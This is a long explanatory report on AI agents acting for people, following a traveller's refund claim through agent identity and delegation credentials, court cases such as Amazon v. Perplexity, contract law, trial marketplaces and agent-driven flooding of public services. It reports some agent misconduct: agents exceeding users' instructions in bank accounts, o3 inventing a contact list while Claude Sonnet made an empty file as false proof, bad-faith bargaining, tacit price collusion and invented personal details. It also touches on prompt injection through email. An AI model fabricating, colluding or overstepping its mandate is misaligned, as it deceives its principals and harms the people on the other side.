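| Which agent is it? | A faulty agent files hundreds of duplicate claims, and the airline can stop it only by blocking all agents, including hers. |
| Who is its principal? | The airline pays €240 to a thief who found her booking number. |
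| What may it do? | The airline accepts the cancellation of her return flight. |

When a software agent logs in to an airline's site with a traveller's password, the airline can see whose account it is, but the login also suggests that the traveller is acting herself. Riedl and Desai call this kind of problem a "disclosure problem". A business needs to know that an agent is acting for a principal before it can decide whether to deal with her, but computer scientists have mostly modelled only the user and her agent, leaving out the business. When a human agent hides his principal, the law holds the agent to the contract. That would not help the airline against a program, so it would have to find the person behind it.

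### Browser names and signed requests

When a browser requests a page, it normally sends a line of text, called the user-agent string, that names the browser. A website can use this string to recognise an agent, but only if the agent's maker wants it recognised, because software can omit the string or copy another browser's.

A signed request is much harder to fake. The agent's provider creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The agent's software uses the private key to compute a signature from parts of each request, such as the web address and the time. The website then checks the signature with the public key. An impostor can copy the provider's name but can't produce a valid signature without the private key, and a copy of an old request will have the wrong time on it.

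The signature shows that someone with the provider's private key sent the request. The airline knows which company to complain to, but not which customer the agent works for or what she has allowed. Signing also works best when the agent runs on the provider's computers. If it runs in a browser on the traveller's laptop, the key may have to be there too, and someone could copy it.

### Identifiers for individual agents

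A provider may run thousands of copies of the same agent at once. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance, such as a single chat session with Claude 3. It compares these to aircraft IDs, which identify one particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about other 747s. If the traveller's agent sent the same claim forty times, the airline could report its ID, and the provider could stop that instance without affecting other customers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that IDs could help detect an agent that harms several businesses on different platforms.

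*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested attaching identifiers to certain outputs, such as purchases, together with an "agent card" that could list test results and earlier incidents. A2A, a protocol through which agents pass tasks to each other, now has agent cards too. But according to *AIP* (2026), the identities on them are self-declared, and nothing ties a card to the agent that presents it. An unsigned identifier is no more reliable than the name a browser gives a website, which any software can fake. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that identifiers can also be stolen.

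### Delegation credentials

A delegation credential is a checkable digital record of which agent acts for whom and within what limits. Many proposals build on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets an app read a user's calendar without learning her password. She approves the request on the calendar service's own page, and the service gives the app a token, a string of characters that unlocks only the data she agreed to share. A related standard, OpenID Connect, adds a token with information about the user. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) extends both standards to agents, and would let a user set rules in one place for all her agents.

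OAuth suits agents poorly unless developers adapt it. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and that permission passes only once, from one program to one service. But an agent may work overnight and give part of the job to a sub-agent. Developers then either let the agent reuse the user's own token, so that services can't tell the agent from the user, or give it a permanent key with far too much access. It is safer to keep the real credentials in a separate vault and give the agent only a reference to them. A thief can't use a copied reference, and the user can cancel it without changing her password.

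Sub-agents need their own limits. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) requires that no one in a delegation chain pass on more permission than they hold, and recommends that each permission expire. But in April 2026, *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every service along such a chain trace the permission back to the person who first gave it.

Checking an agent's credentials takes little computing power. *AIP* presents a working system that checks a simple credential in less than a fifth of a millisecond and adds at most 380 bytes for each further agent in the chain. The system also rejected all 600 attacks in its developers' tests, though the developers chose the attacks themselves. Getting airlines, shops and providers all to adopt compatible systems would be harder.

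### Payment mandates

Payment companies have a strong reason to agree on rules because they need to know whether a cardholder approved a purchase. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes several of their schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop check which agent it is dealing with. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, standardises the checkout. Mastercard has proposed a scheme called Verifiable Intent.

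In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user's approval is a signed mandate. The mandate is tied to a hash of the transaction, a short code computed from its contents, so changing the price or product invalidates the mandate. The protocol also returns a receipt, which could help in a later payment dispute. Other researchers have proposed an extension that lets each mandate work only once, to stop anyone from submitting it again.

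A spending limit can still fail if several agents share it. Suppose the traveller sets a total limit of €500 and two sub-agents each find a €300 replacement ticket at the same moment. Each purchase is within the limit when checked alone, so both could go through. *Provable Authority* proposes reserving the money before issuing a single-use credential, so that the second purchase would fail. Like the other payment schemes, this would help control what the agent buys, but the airline couldn't use it to check whether the agent may settle a refund claim.

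### One credential from issue to revocation

*Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal from November, describes the full lifecycle of a delegation credential. If the airline adopted it, the traveller's agent software would send a registration request, and the airline would reply with a single-use random number. The software would then return technical evidence about the device that holds the agent's private key, a mandate listing what the agent may do and until when, and the traveller's signature approving the mandate. The airline would check all three and store the agent's public key under the traveller's account, separately from her own login.

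When the agent later makes a request, the airline runs through a series of checks in a fixed order.

| What the airline checks | What the check would catch |
|---|---|
| The credential exists and nobody has revoked it | An agent she dismissed last week |
| The request is meant for this airline's site | A fake airline site passing on the agent's signature |
| The random number is new and unused | A copy of yesterday's request |
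| The signature is valid | A sender without the agent's private key |
| The request counter has gone up | A second copy of the key, which leads the airline to revoke the credential |
| The mandate is the registered one and has not expired | An agent with altered limits |
| The mandate permits the action | Cancelling her return flight |
| The proof of identity is strong enough | A weakly protected agent asking for a payout |
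| Her approval is attached, if the action needs it | A settlement she has not seen |

The airline accepted the cancellation of the return flight when the agent used her password, but the same request would now fail the check on permitted actions. The agent could hand part of the claim to a sub-agent only if the mandate allowed it, and only for a narrower task.

The credential ends when the mandate expires, an administrator withdraws it, the device fails a later inspection, or a gap appears in the chained record of the agent's actions. In each case, the traveller keeps her airline account. *Delegation Rights* (2026) considers this essential and adds that revocation should stop any action the agent has already scheduled. Revocation can still come too late if the airline relies on an old list of valid credentials. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with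 Blockchain Integration* (2026) therefore includes up-to-date revocation status in each check.

If a booking agent acts for both a traveller and her employer, it should be able to keep working for the employer after she dismisses it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that records each authorisation separately and lets the agent keep its access as long as at least one independent authorisation remains.

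### What a valid credential cannot prove

Suppose the mandate allows the agent to "settle the claim for booking 417". The agent accepts a €240 voucher, although the traveller wanted cash. Every check succeeds because the credential is genuine and the mandate covers the action. The airline can tell that she authorised a settlement, but not whether she wanted this one.

A more detailed mandate would have prevented the mistake, but she would have had to think of vouchers when she wrote it. The airline could also require her to approve the exact settlement. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a protocol that ties approval to a standard description of the operation, so that the agent can't show her one thing and do another, though she might still approve the description without reading it.

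A credential cannot show why an agent acted. If hidden instructions in an email lead the agent to put its user's passport number in a message to an airline, the agent signs that message with the same key as any other. If the agent's provider earns a commission from a claims company, the agent can recommend that company within its mandate and still be disloyal to its user. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a separate document for claims about reliability, because an identity credential shows only who is acting and with what authority.

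Registration is another weak point. A thief who has taken over the traveller's account, and whatever she uses to sign, could register his own agent and obtain a valid credential for it. The airline would then have good technical evidence that the thief's agent acts for the traveller, even though it does not.

Credentials may protect the airline more than the traveller. A mandate she signed would probably be strong evidence of apparent authority, so she might have more trouble disowning the voucher than if the agent had used her password.

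### Amazon v. Perplexity

A principal's permission also doesn't oblige a third party to admit her agent. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court over this since November 2025. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop in the user's Amazon account. Amazon accused Perplexity of breaking an earlier agreement to pause this feature and of disguising the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

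Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. The judge held that the users' authorisation of the assistant did not override Amazon's ban on it, according to Mondaq.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, Comet runs on the user's computer and exchanges data with Amazon from there. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon argued that those instructions made Perplexity responsible for the visit, but the judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers.

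The hacking law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, and the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the judges also worried about exposing ordinary users to criminal charges and applied the principle that courts should read unclear criminal laws in favour of the accused. They limited the decision to the meaning of "access" in these laws and the facts before them, and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds.

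The ruling leaves users' legal position uncertain. The court confirms in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue users instead. He also expects courts to look closely at how much a provider helps its users, because a provider that helps enough may legally become the one acting.

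Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, which relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing in November, the trial judge suggested that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might go forward, according to Eslinger's *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (2026).

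By 1 December the judge had removed some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). Amazon may now try to prove that Perplexity broke the law on those devices, but the judge has not found that it did.

In September Amazon also blocked Muse, a personal agent from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the details go into secure storage and that Muse can use them without seeing them. If so, Muse has something like the vault described above, but Amazon still can't tell from a login whether a customer or Muse is using the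 account.

### Agents in bank accounts

Banks face the same difficulty with more money at risk. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by the news site Axios on 22 October, that unvetted agents were getting into accounts at US banks. Customers had often given the agents their passwords without the banks' approval. Some agents had also contacted call centres, and some seemed to act beyond their users' instructions, according to the summary in IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

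According to a senior bank official cited in Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026), banks have trouble telling one agent from another, and an authorised agent from one that has gone rogue. Unnamed sources said that agents had exceeded their instructions, while Morgan Stanley said it had not seen "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. These accounts may be hard to reconcile because banks can't easily see what a customer told her agent.

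Several banks have responded by shutting agents out. JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents that use customers' passwords, and a spokesperson told customers not to share their passwords with anyone. The chief executive of the broker Charles Schwab said it was blocking "tens and twenties" of attempts by major agents each week. That number is small, but it can include only the agents Schwab recognises.

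Some banks let outside services connect without the customer's password. Citigroup allows approved services to read financial information but not to log in as the customer or move money. Schwab is developing connections through which agents could retrieve balances and do research. Such connections let a bank identify the service and limit what it does. But read-only access doesn't let an agent pay bills, so a customer who wants hers to do that may still be tempted to hand over her password.

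### Disclosure rules and standards

The law so far covers only part of what a third party might want to know. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An airline employee who chats with the traveller's agent should therefore learn that it is software. The article does not require the agent to name the traveller or state what she has authorised, and it gives the airline's web server no way to recognise the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that providers could use identifiers to help meet such duties.

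Technical standards are also incomplete. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has opened a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and agent identity is on the agenda of its AI Agent Standards Initiative, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. The World Wide Web Consortium has a general format for digital claims that a recipient can check for tampering. But companies that sell agent platforms increasingly issue identifiers in their own formats, and an airline would have to support each format separately.

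In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) stated that it was too early to tell whether agent identity systems would be effective or practical on a large scale. A year later, researchers were still publishing new designs, and there is little evidence from everyday use. Tests of speed and resistance to attack do not show whether a credential would reduce fraud at an airline or unwanted transfers at a bank.

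### Privacy, gatekeepers and small agents

The traveller can now look up fares without giving her name. If all her agent's requests carried an identifier linked to her, airlines could recognise her across searches and perhaps charge her more. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could also use IDs to target particular agents and their users.

These risks are a reason to disclose only what each situation requires. An agent comparing fares might need to show only its provider's signature, while an agent collecting €240 should have to show who is owed the money. *Visibility into AI Agents* also proposes making identifiers visible only to certain parties, and Chan finds identifiers most justified where an agent makes financial transactions or contacts real people. Even with selective disclosure, her own provider could still see her searches.

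Agents that identify themselves are also easier to block. A website can use the identification to block dangerous agents, but it can also block a competitor's. Amazon says that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part. Perplexity replies that Amazon wants to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, The Indian Express reports in *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon has also tested its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys from other companies' websites. Companies that expect their agents to be blocked have good reason to disguise them as human visitors, so a rule that requires identification may not work unless it also limits the reasons for which websites can block agents.

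The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and the browser maker Mozilla supported Perplexity in the appeal (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026). The appeals court was also concerned about competition, and wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". But Goldman points out that website owners need some power to keep visitors out to defend against attacks, though he expects them to claim more than they need.

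Small agents could be excluded even if nobody intends it. An airline might accept signatures only from a short list of well-known providers, which would shut out someone who runs an open-source agent at home. A system that requires approved hardware could shut out people with older computers. Payment networks could have a similar effect, and Mondaq expects they may shape this market before courts or regulators do.

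One way to include small agents is to let someone other than a large provider vouch for them. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* describes a system in which a principal can authorise any person, organisation or agent, and the business checks whether the chain of permissions leads back to a source it trusts. The traveller's bank or government could be that source. She could then use an agent she built herself, if the airline accepted the bank's or government's confirmation of her identity and her own statement of what the agent may do.

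## How parties represented by agents misunderstand each other

An airline's agent writes to a traveller's agent, "We can offer full credit for booking 417." The airline means a voucher for a later flight, but the traveller's agent takes "credit" in the sense used on card statements, as money returned to the card. It accepts and tells the traveller, "Full refund agreed." Both agents record the claim as settled, and she learns about the voucher weeks later, when no money has arrived.

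To understand each other, two parties must mean roughly the same thing by their words, have some idea of what the other wants, and be able to notice and correct any remaining errors. People can usually do all this easily on a phone call. If the traveller had called the airline herself, she would probably have asked when the money would reach her account, and the clerk would have told her that she was getting a voucher instead.

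If only the traveller uses an agent, the clerk can still ask questions, but the agent answers by guessing what she wants. Much commercial bargaining by agents still has an agent on only one side, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Australia's Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August. Pactum's agents negotiate with human suppliers to Walmart, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates with carriers, most of whom are human.

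When both sides use agents, neither person sees the other's words. Each reads a summary from their own agent, which repeats that agent's interpretation, so both can be satisfied for a while even though they have misunderstood each other. Reid and colleagues use the term "semantic divergence" for cases where agents from different organisations use the same words with different meanings. They call the result a silent failure, because each agent acts on its own interpretation and nothing looks wrong.

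### Forms, definitions and repair

One remedy is to have agents exchange a form with fixed fields instead of free text. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that is accurate but doesn't mention the departure airport or class of travel. The booking agent assumes the contractor is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, the empty fields would have stopped the booking until someone asked the contractor.

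A form helps less when the two sides understand a field differently. The airline's agent could enter "credit, €240" under "settlement", and the traveller's agent would still tell her that her money was on its way. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations agree in advance on what the important terms mean and test their agents together before relying on them. A company can do this with its regular suppliers, but a traveller who claims one refund in five years is unlikely to sign such an agreement with an airline.

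A misunderstanding can persist even after someone has pointed it out. Reid and colleagues recount an incident from 2025 in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. While helping to organise an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them that there was no list. The agents were supposed to be working together, and none had anything to gain from the confusion.

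### What contract law makes of "full credit"

Common-law courts mostly judge agreement by what the parties said and did. Someone who accepts an offer has to honour what the other side could reasonably take the acceptance to mean, whatever she privately thought. If a reasonable customer would have understood from the whole offer that "credit" meant a voucher, the traveller has probably accepted a voucher. If a reasonable customer would have understood it to mean money, the airline probably owes her money. If the words fit both readings equally well, a court might decide that the traveller and the airline never agreed.

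Under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly all US states have adopted, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) included a similar rule in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can adopt as their own law. UNCITRAL adopted the model law in July 2024, and the law covers AI and deals between machines, according to the UN Information Service (2024).

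Article 7 of the model law lets the parties agree on how to attribute a program's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the program for that purpose, and a surprising outcome alone does not change this. The traveller therefore couldn't escape the settlement just by showing that her agent had surprised her. UNCITRAL's official guide explains that the text avoids the words "autonomous" and "decision" because they might suggest that a program has a will of its own.

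Under an exception in the optional Article 8, a party may not rely on a program's action if the program's user could not reasonably have expected it and the party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If the airline's agent offered €2,400 for a €240 ticket, the traveller probably couldn't keep the extra money. The exception would help her less with the voucher. She did not expect her agent to accept one, but the airline saw only an ordinary acceptance and had no reason to suspect a problem. If her agent had replied, "Please send the refund to her card," the airline would have had a reason.

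### Quoine v B2C2

If only the airline's agent had read that reply, the airline's staff would not have known about the mistake, which would raise the harder question of whose knowledge counts. The Singapore Court of Appeal addressed this question for contracts made by programs in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). As far as the judges knew, nobody had raised the issue of mistake in algorithmic trading before.

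B2C2, a trading firm, sold on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange through software that set its prices from the other orders there. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, so that the software could keep running when there were too few orders to set a price. On 19 April 2017, after Quoine had failed to update several systems, the exchange's software treated two customers who traded with borrowed ether as unable to repay their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. The 13 trades took about 3,092 bitcoin from the customers' accounts in exchange for 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

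Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. A mistake about the background to a deal usually doesn't count. The judges cited an English case of 1871 in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats in the belief that they were old. A seller who merely keeps quiet about such a belief can hold the buyer to the bargain, unless he knows the buyer thinks the seller is promising old oats.

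Neither side's staff knew about the trades until afterwards, so the majority of the judges asked what the programmer, Boonen, had known. They could do this because B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, and its behaviour therefore followed from his choices. The majority considered what he knew from the time of programming until the contract was made, so a trader who later noticed an error and left the program running to exploit it could not plead ignorance.

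The majority then asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept his fallback price, and whether he had acted to exploit such a mistake. They accepted that he chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2, and that he thought a trade at that price was unlikely. They also found that the customers were mistaken about how reliably the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim.

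According to the Singapore Law Review, Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have let a court set a contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have found it obvious that a fundamental error had occurred. Quoine had proposed a similar test, which imagined the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the deal. The majority called this artificial because the parties had chosen to let their programs trade and had not reserved a right to check the results.

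The majority's test fits language-model agents badly. Boonen could explain why he chose the number 10, but nobody chose the words "full credit", and the same agent might have written "voucher" an hour later. The provider's engineers don't know about booking 417. The airline's staff might discover the misunderstanding in time, but only if they read the messages, so a company could be in a stronger legal position if its staff didn't read them. The judges limited this advantage by treating wilful blindness as actual knowledge. Mance's approach would be easier to apply to such agents, but it would also leave more automated deals open to challenge.

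Businesses can settle some of these questions in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for this purpose, but the European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 draft. In 2025, the institute adopted separate model rules for consumers who use digital assistants to make contracts.

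### Two trial marketplaces

Researchers have begun to test what happens when agents represent both buyers and sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, with invented customers and businesses, including Mexican restaurants. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. It can search, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay. It starts without information about which businesses can meet the request or at what price, and the businesses start without the customer's budget or preferences, so the agents have to get these details from each other.

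Bansal and colleagues tested models from 2025 in an artificial market. The best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers, but only when the search function worked perfectly, and their results became much worse as the market grew. All the models also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a good offer. A restaurant could win customers by answering quickly, even if another restaurant suited them better. Current agents may do better than these 2025 models.

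Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a smaller trial with real people and belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each had $100 to spend. Their agents then posted offers, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting anyone.

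The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants carried out the deals from only one of the all-Opus runs, meeting afterwards to exchange the goods. The agents in that run had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

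The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model made no difference.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
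| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so a difference of two or three dollars mattered. Opus sold one person's broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Some of the price difference may have come from Opus finding better opportunities rather than bargaining better.

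Participants hardly seemed to notice. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), averaging 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. They also ranked their results from all four runs without knowing how the runs differed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their result with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

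With so few people, the trial could have missed a moderate preference for the stronger model. But the participants could compare four outcomes, which a real customer cannot do. Someone whose agent sold her bike for $38 could not know that another agent could have got $65. The volunteers were also Anthropic employees trading with their colleagues, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that a stronger model is worth having.

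Telling agents to bargain aggressively did not seem to help. Sellers who did so received about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from their higher initial asking prices. Buyers who did so paid no less. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which a brief question would have prevented.

### Bad faith and collusion that nobody ordered

An agent may also mislead the other side without being told to. Reid and colleagues attribute this to a "specification-execution gap", the difference between what a principal meant by an instruction and how the agent interprets it while working. The airline may have promised to treat customers fairly and also told its agent to keep refund costs down. Whether the airline keeps its promise then depends on how the agent weighs fairness against cost. The agent might tell the traveller's agent that a voucher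 is the airline's final offer, even though the airline would pay cash to anyone who insisted.

Game theorists call such unsupported claims "cheap talk". Reid and colleagues also describe an agent that behaves reliably in many small deals and breaks its word when the stakes are highest, and another that finds a flaw in the other agent and builds its strategy around that flaw. A stronger agent is better able to exploit such a flaw, so the gap between Opus and Haiku could widen in a less friendly market. The evidence for bad-faith bargaining comes from simulations, and it is unclear how common such bargaining is in real trade.

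Agents can also collude without anyone telling them to. Suppose several shops each tell an agent to maximise profit on the same products. Each agent observes that its rivals match any price cut, which leaves every shop with less profit, and that they often follow a price rise. The agents all raise their prices and keep them high without exchanging a message. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations. In markets with two or three competitors, profit margins rose by about 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models, but language-model agents have also raised prices together in simulations.

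The principals may not know about the collusion, and they have little reason to investigate because they profit from it. Reid and colleagues therefore want the marketplace to watch for prices that move together and suspend the agents involved. For bad-faith bargaining, they suggest that principals approve large or irreversible deals in advance, have a period to cancel them, and agree on an arbitrator. Under Article 10 of the UNCITRAL model law, the airline also couldn't excuse an unlawful statement merely by saying a program made it.

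### Trusting messages that an agent wrote

People often judge each other by how they write, and an agent can make its principal seem like someone else. One volunteer in Project Deal asked his agent to be pleasant because he didn't want his colleagues to think of him as a haggler. Another asked his agent to write like a down-on-his-luck cowboy, and it used a sad story about worn-out boots to bargain for a folding bike. His colleagues knew that agents were doing the trading and could enjoy the joke, but a stranger selling a bike online might believe the story and lower the price out of sympathy.

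The model invented some of the false details itself. While two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, one agent explained a late reply by saying that life had been busy since moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. The day with the dog went ahead, but outside an experiment the recipient might have asked the person the agent represented about the move when they next met.

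Project Deal didn't measure whether colleagues trusted each other less afterwards. A loss of trust is still plausible, because a kind or apologetic message is partly a sign that the sender took the trouble to write it. Someone who discovers that an agent invented an apology has reason to doubt the sender's other messages, including those the sender wrote without an agent.

### Whether agents could improve understanding

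People also misunderstand each other when no software is involved, often because asking another question is tedious or embarrassing. An agent can ask ten questions without either problem. It can also translate for a traveller who doesn't speak the airline's language, and pick out the two conditions that matter from twelve pages of terms. Bansal and colleagues point out that businesses rarely list every possible version of a product on their websites. A customer would have to phone to find out about the others, while two agents could go through them with little effort. In Project Deal, 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

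Agents can keep asking questions without losing patience, but so far they have not often done so. In *AM-Bench* they seldom asked about incomplete instructions, and in Magentic Marketplace they tended to accept the first proposal. Reid and colleagues recommend training or instructing agents to ask when something is unclear. They also recommend that each agent record how it interpreted each message, so that someone investigating the refund could see that the agent had read "credit" as money.

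Summaries and translations can hide an important word. The traveller's agent turned "full credit" into "full refund", and she had no reason to look at the original. One safeguard would be to send both principals the same short statement before the deal becomes binding, such as "€240 as a flight voucher, no money back". The traveller would probably notice the mistake, since she wanted cash. But she would have to read the statement, and most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command that was shown to them.

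## How cheap requests strain courts and public services

When the traveller finds out about the voucher, she still wants her money, so her agent takes the dispute to the public complaints office. The agent finds the right form, looks up the passenger rights rules and files a four-page complaint within minutes. Without an agent she might have given up, because the form alone would have taken her an afternoon.

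Many public bodies depend on people giving up because a process takes time or expertise. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems*, by the British civic-technology group mySociety, describes this as rationing through friction. As a result, fewer people object to planning applications, request official documents or answer consultations.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) divides this friction into three burdens: learning the rules, complying with the procedure, and the stress of dealing with officials. Agents can reduce all three by explaining the rules, drafting the text and handling the follow-up. Even modest help can raise demand. When Boston introduced an app for requesting municipal services, reports rose by 33%.

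Suppose a passenger complains whenever she expects to gain more than complaining costs her. A complaint takes three hours, and she values her time at €20 an hour, so it costs her €60. Each week, 400 passengers expect to gain more than that. The office can decide 400 complaints a week and has 800 waiting, so a new complaint waits two weeks. Then agents reduce the cost to €5, and another 200 passengers a week find it worth complaining. The table uses these invented figures to show the situation after a year with the same staff.

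| Situation | New complaints per week | Decisions per week | Complaints waiting after a year | Wait for a new complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 400 | 400 | 800 | 2 weeks |
| Agents make complaining cheaper | 600 | 400 | 11,200 | 28 weeks |
| Each complaint also takes staff 25% longer | 600 | 320 | 15,360 | 48 weeks |

In practice the queue would probably stop growing eventually, because money that arrives in a year is worth less and some passengers would no longer bother to claim it. The long wait would then limit demand, as filling in the form used to.

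Each of these agents has understood its principal correctly and stayed within its authority. The queue is a cooperation failure, in which agents serve their own principals but together produce a bad outcome. The queue also delays people who write their complaints themselves. Clearer instructions and approval requests would not shorten it, and more capable agents might make it longer.

### Eighty-four possible cases

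Schmitz and colleagues call this agentic flooding. The term applies when agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service, and the surge substantially strains the service. Their definition of an agent includes ordinary chatbots that can use tools such as web search, so a letter that a chatbot writes and a person posts herself also counts as a request caused by an agent.

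The search covered 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as tax, health and elections. A language model suggested 2,288 services that might be affected and searched the web for evidence. A human reviewer checked the suggestions and made the final decisions. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests cheaper, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI. Only 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three conditions, and the third excluded the most.

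The cases include freedom-of-information requests in Australia, objections to property valuations in the Netherlands, and comments on Japan's energy plan. In Brazil, some people tried to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. A few cases involved organised campaigns, such as mass challenges to US voter rolls, but most involved ordinary people acting in good faith.

Requests became more complex in 90% of the cases, more numerous in 60%, and both in half. In 87%, the main mechanism was that people could generate text with little effort and then submit it themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of more advanced uses, such as agents that navigate government websites on their own. Their method could easily miss such uses, because officials can recognise a chatbot's style in a long letter but not in a form with ten short fields.

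The dataset does not show that AI caused any of the surges. Only 25 cases include request counts over time, and some of those counts began rising before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Officials blamed AI in 58 cases. Schmitz and colleagues point out that any other explanation would require many sources in different countries to make the same mistake independently. But officials everywhere read the same news about AI, so their judgements may not be fully independent. The researchers also recorded only services where they found signs of flooding, so the number 84 does not indicate how common flooding is.

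### Which services are most exposed

In the more serious cases, such as tax objections and civil claims, a successful request was worth a lot of money or legally obliged the authority to do more work, and the difficulty of applying had been the main limit on demand. A court that accepts any number of claims of any length has relied on most people not knowing how to write one, whereas a tax office that accepts one return per person each year has a firm limit on numbers.

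A surge also does less harm to an office that uses structured forms, because it can process some requests automatically instead of answering every letter individually. A surge in benefit claims can exceed the budget, because many budgets cover only the share of entitled people expected to claim.

Companies may also file requests in bulk. The claims company that would keep €60 of the traveller's refund earns more with every passenger it signs up, and generated text makes each extra claim cheaper to prepare. Schmitz and colleagues note that such companies were submitting template claims for flight delays before they had language models.

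### Lawsuits without lawyers in the United States

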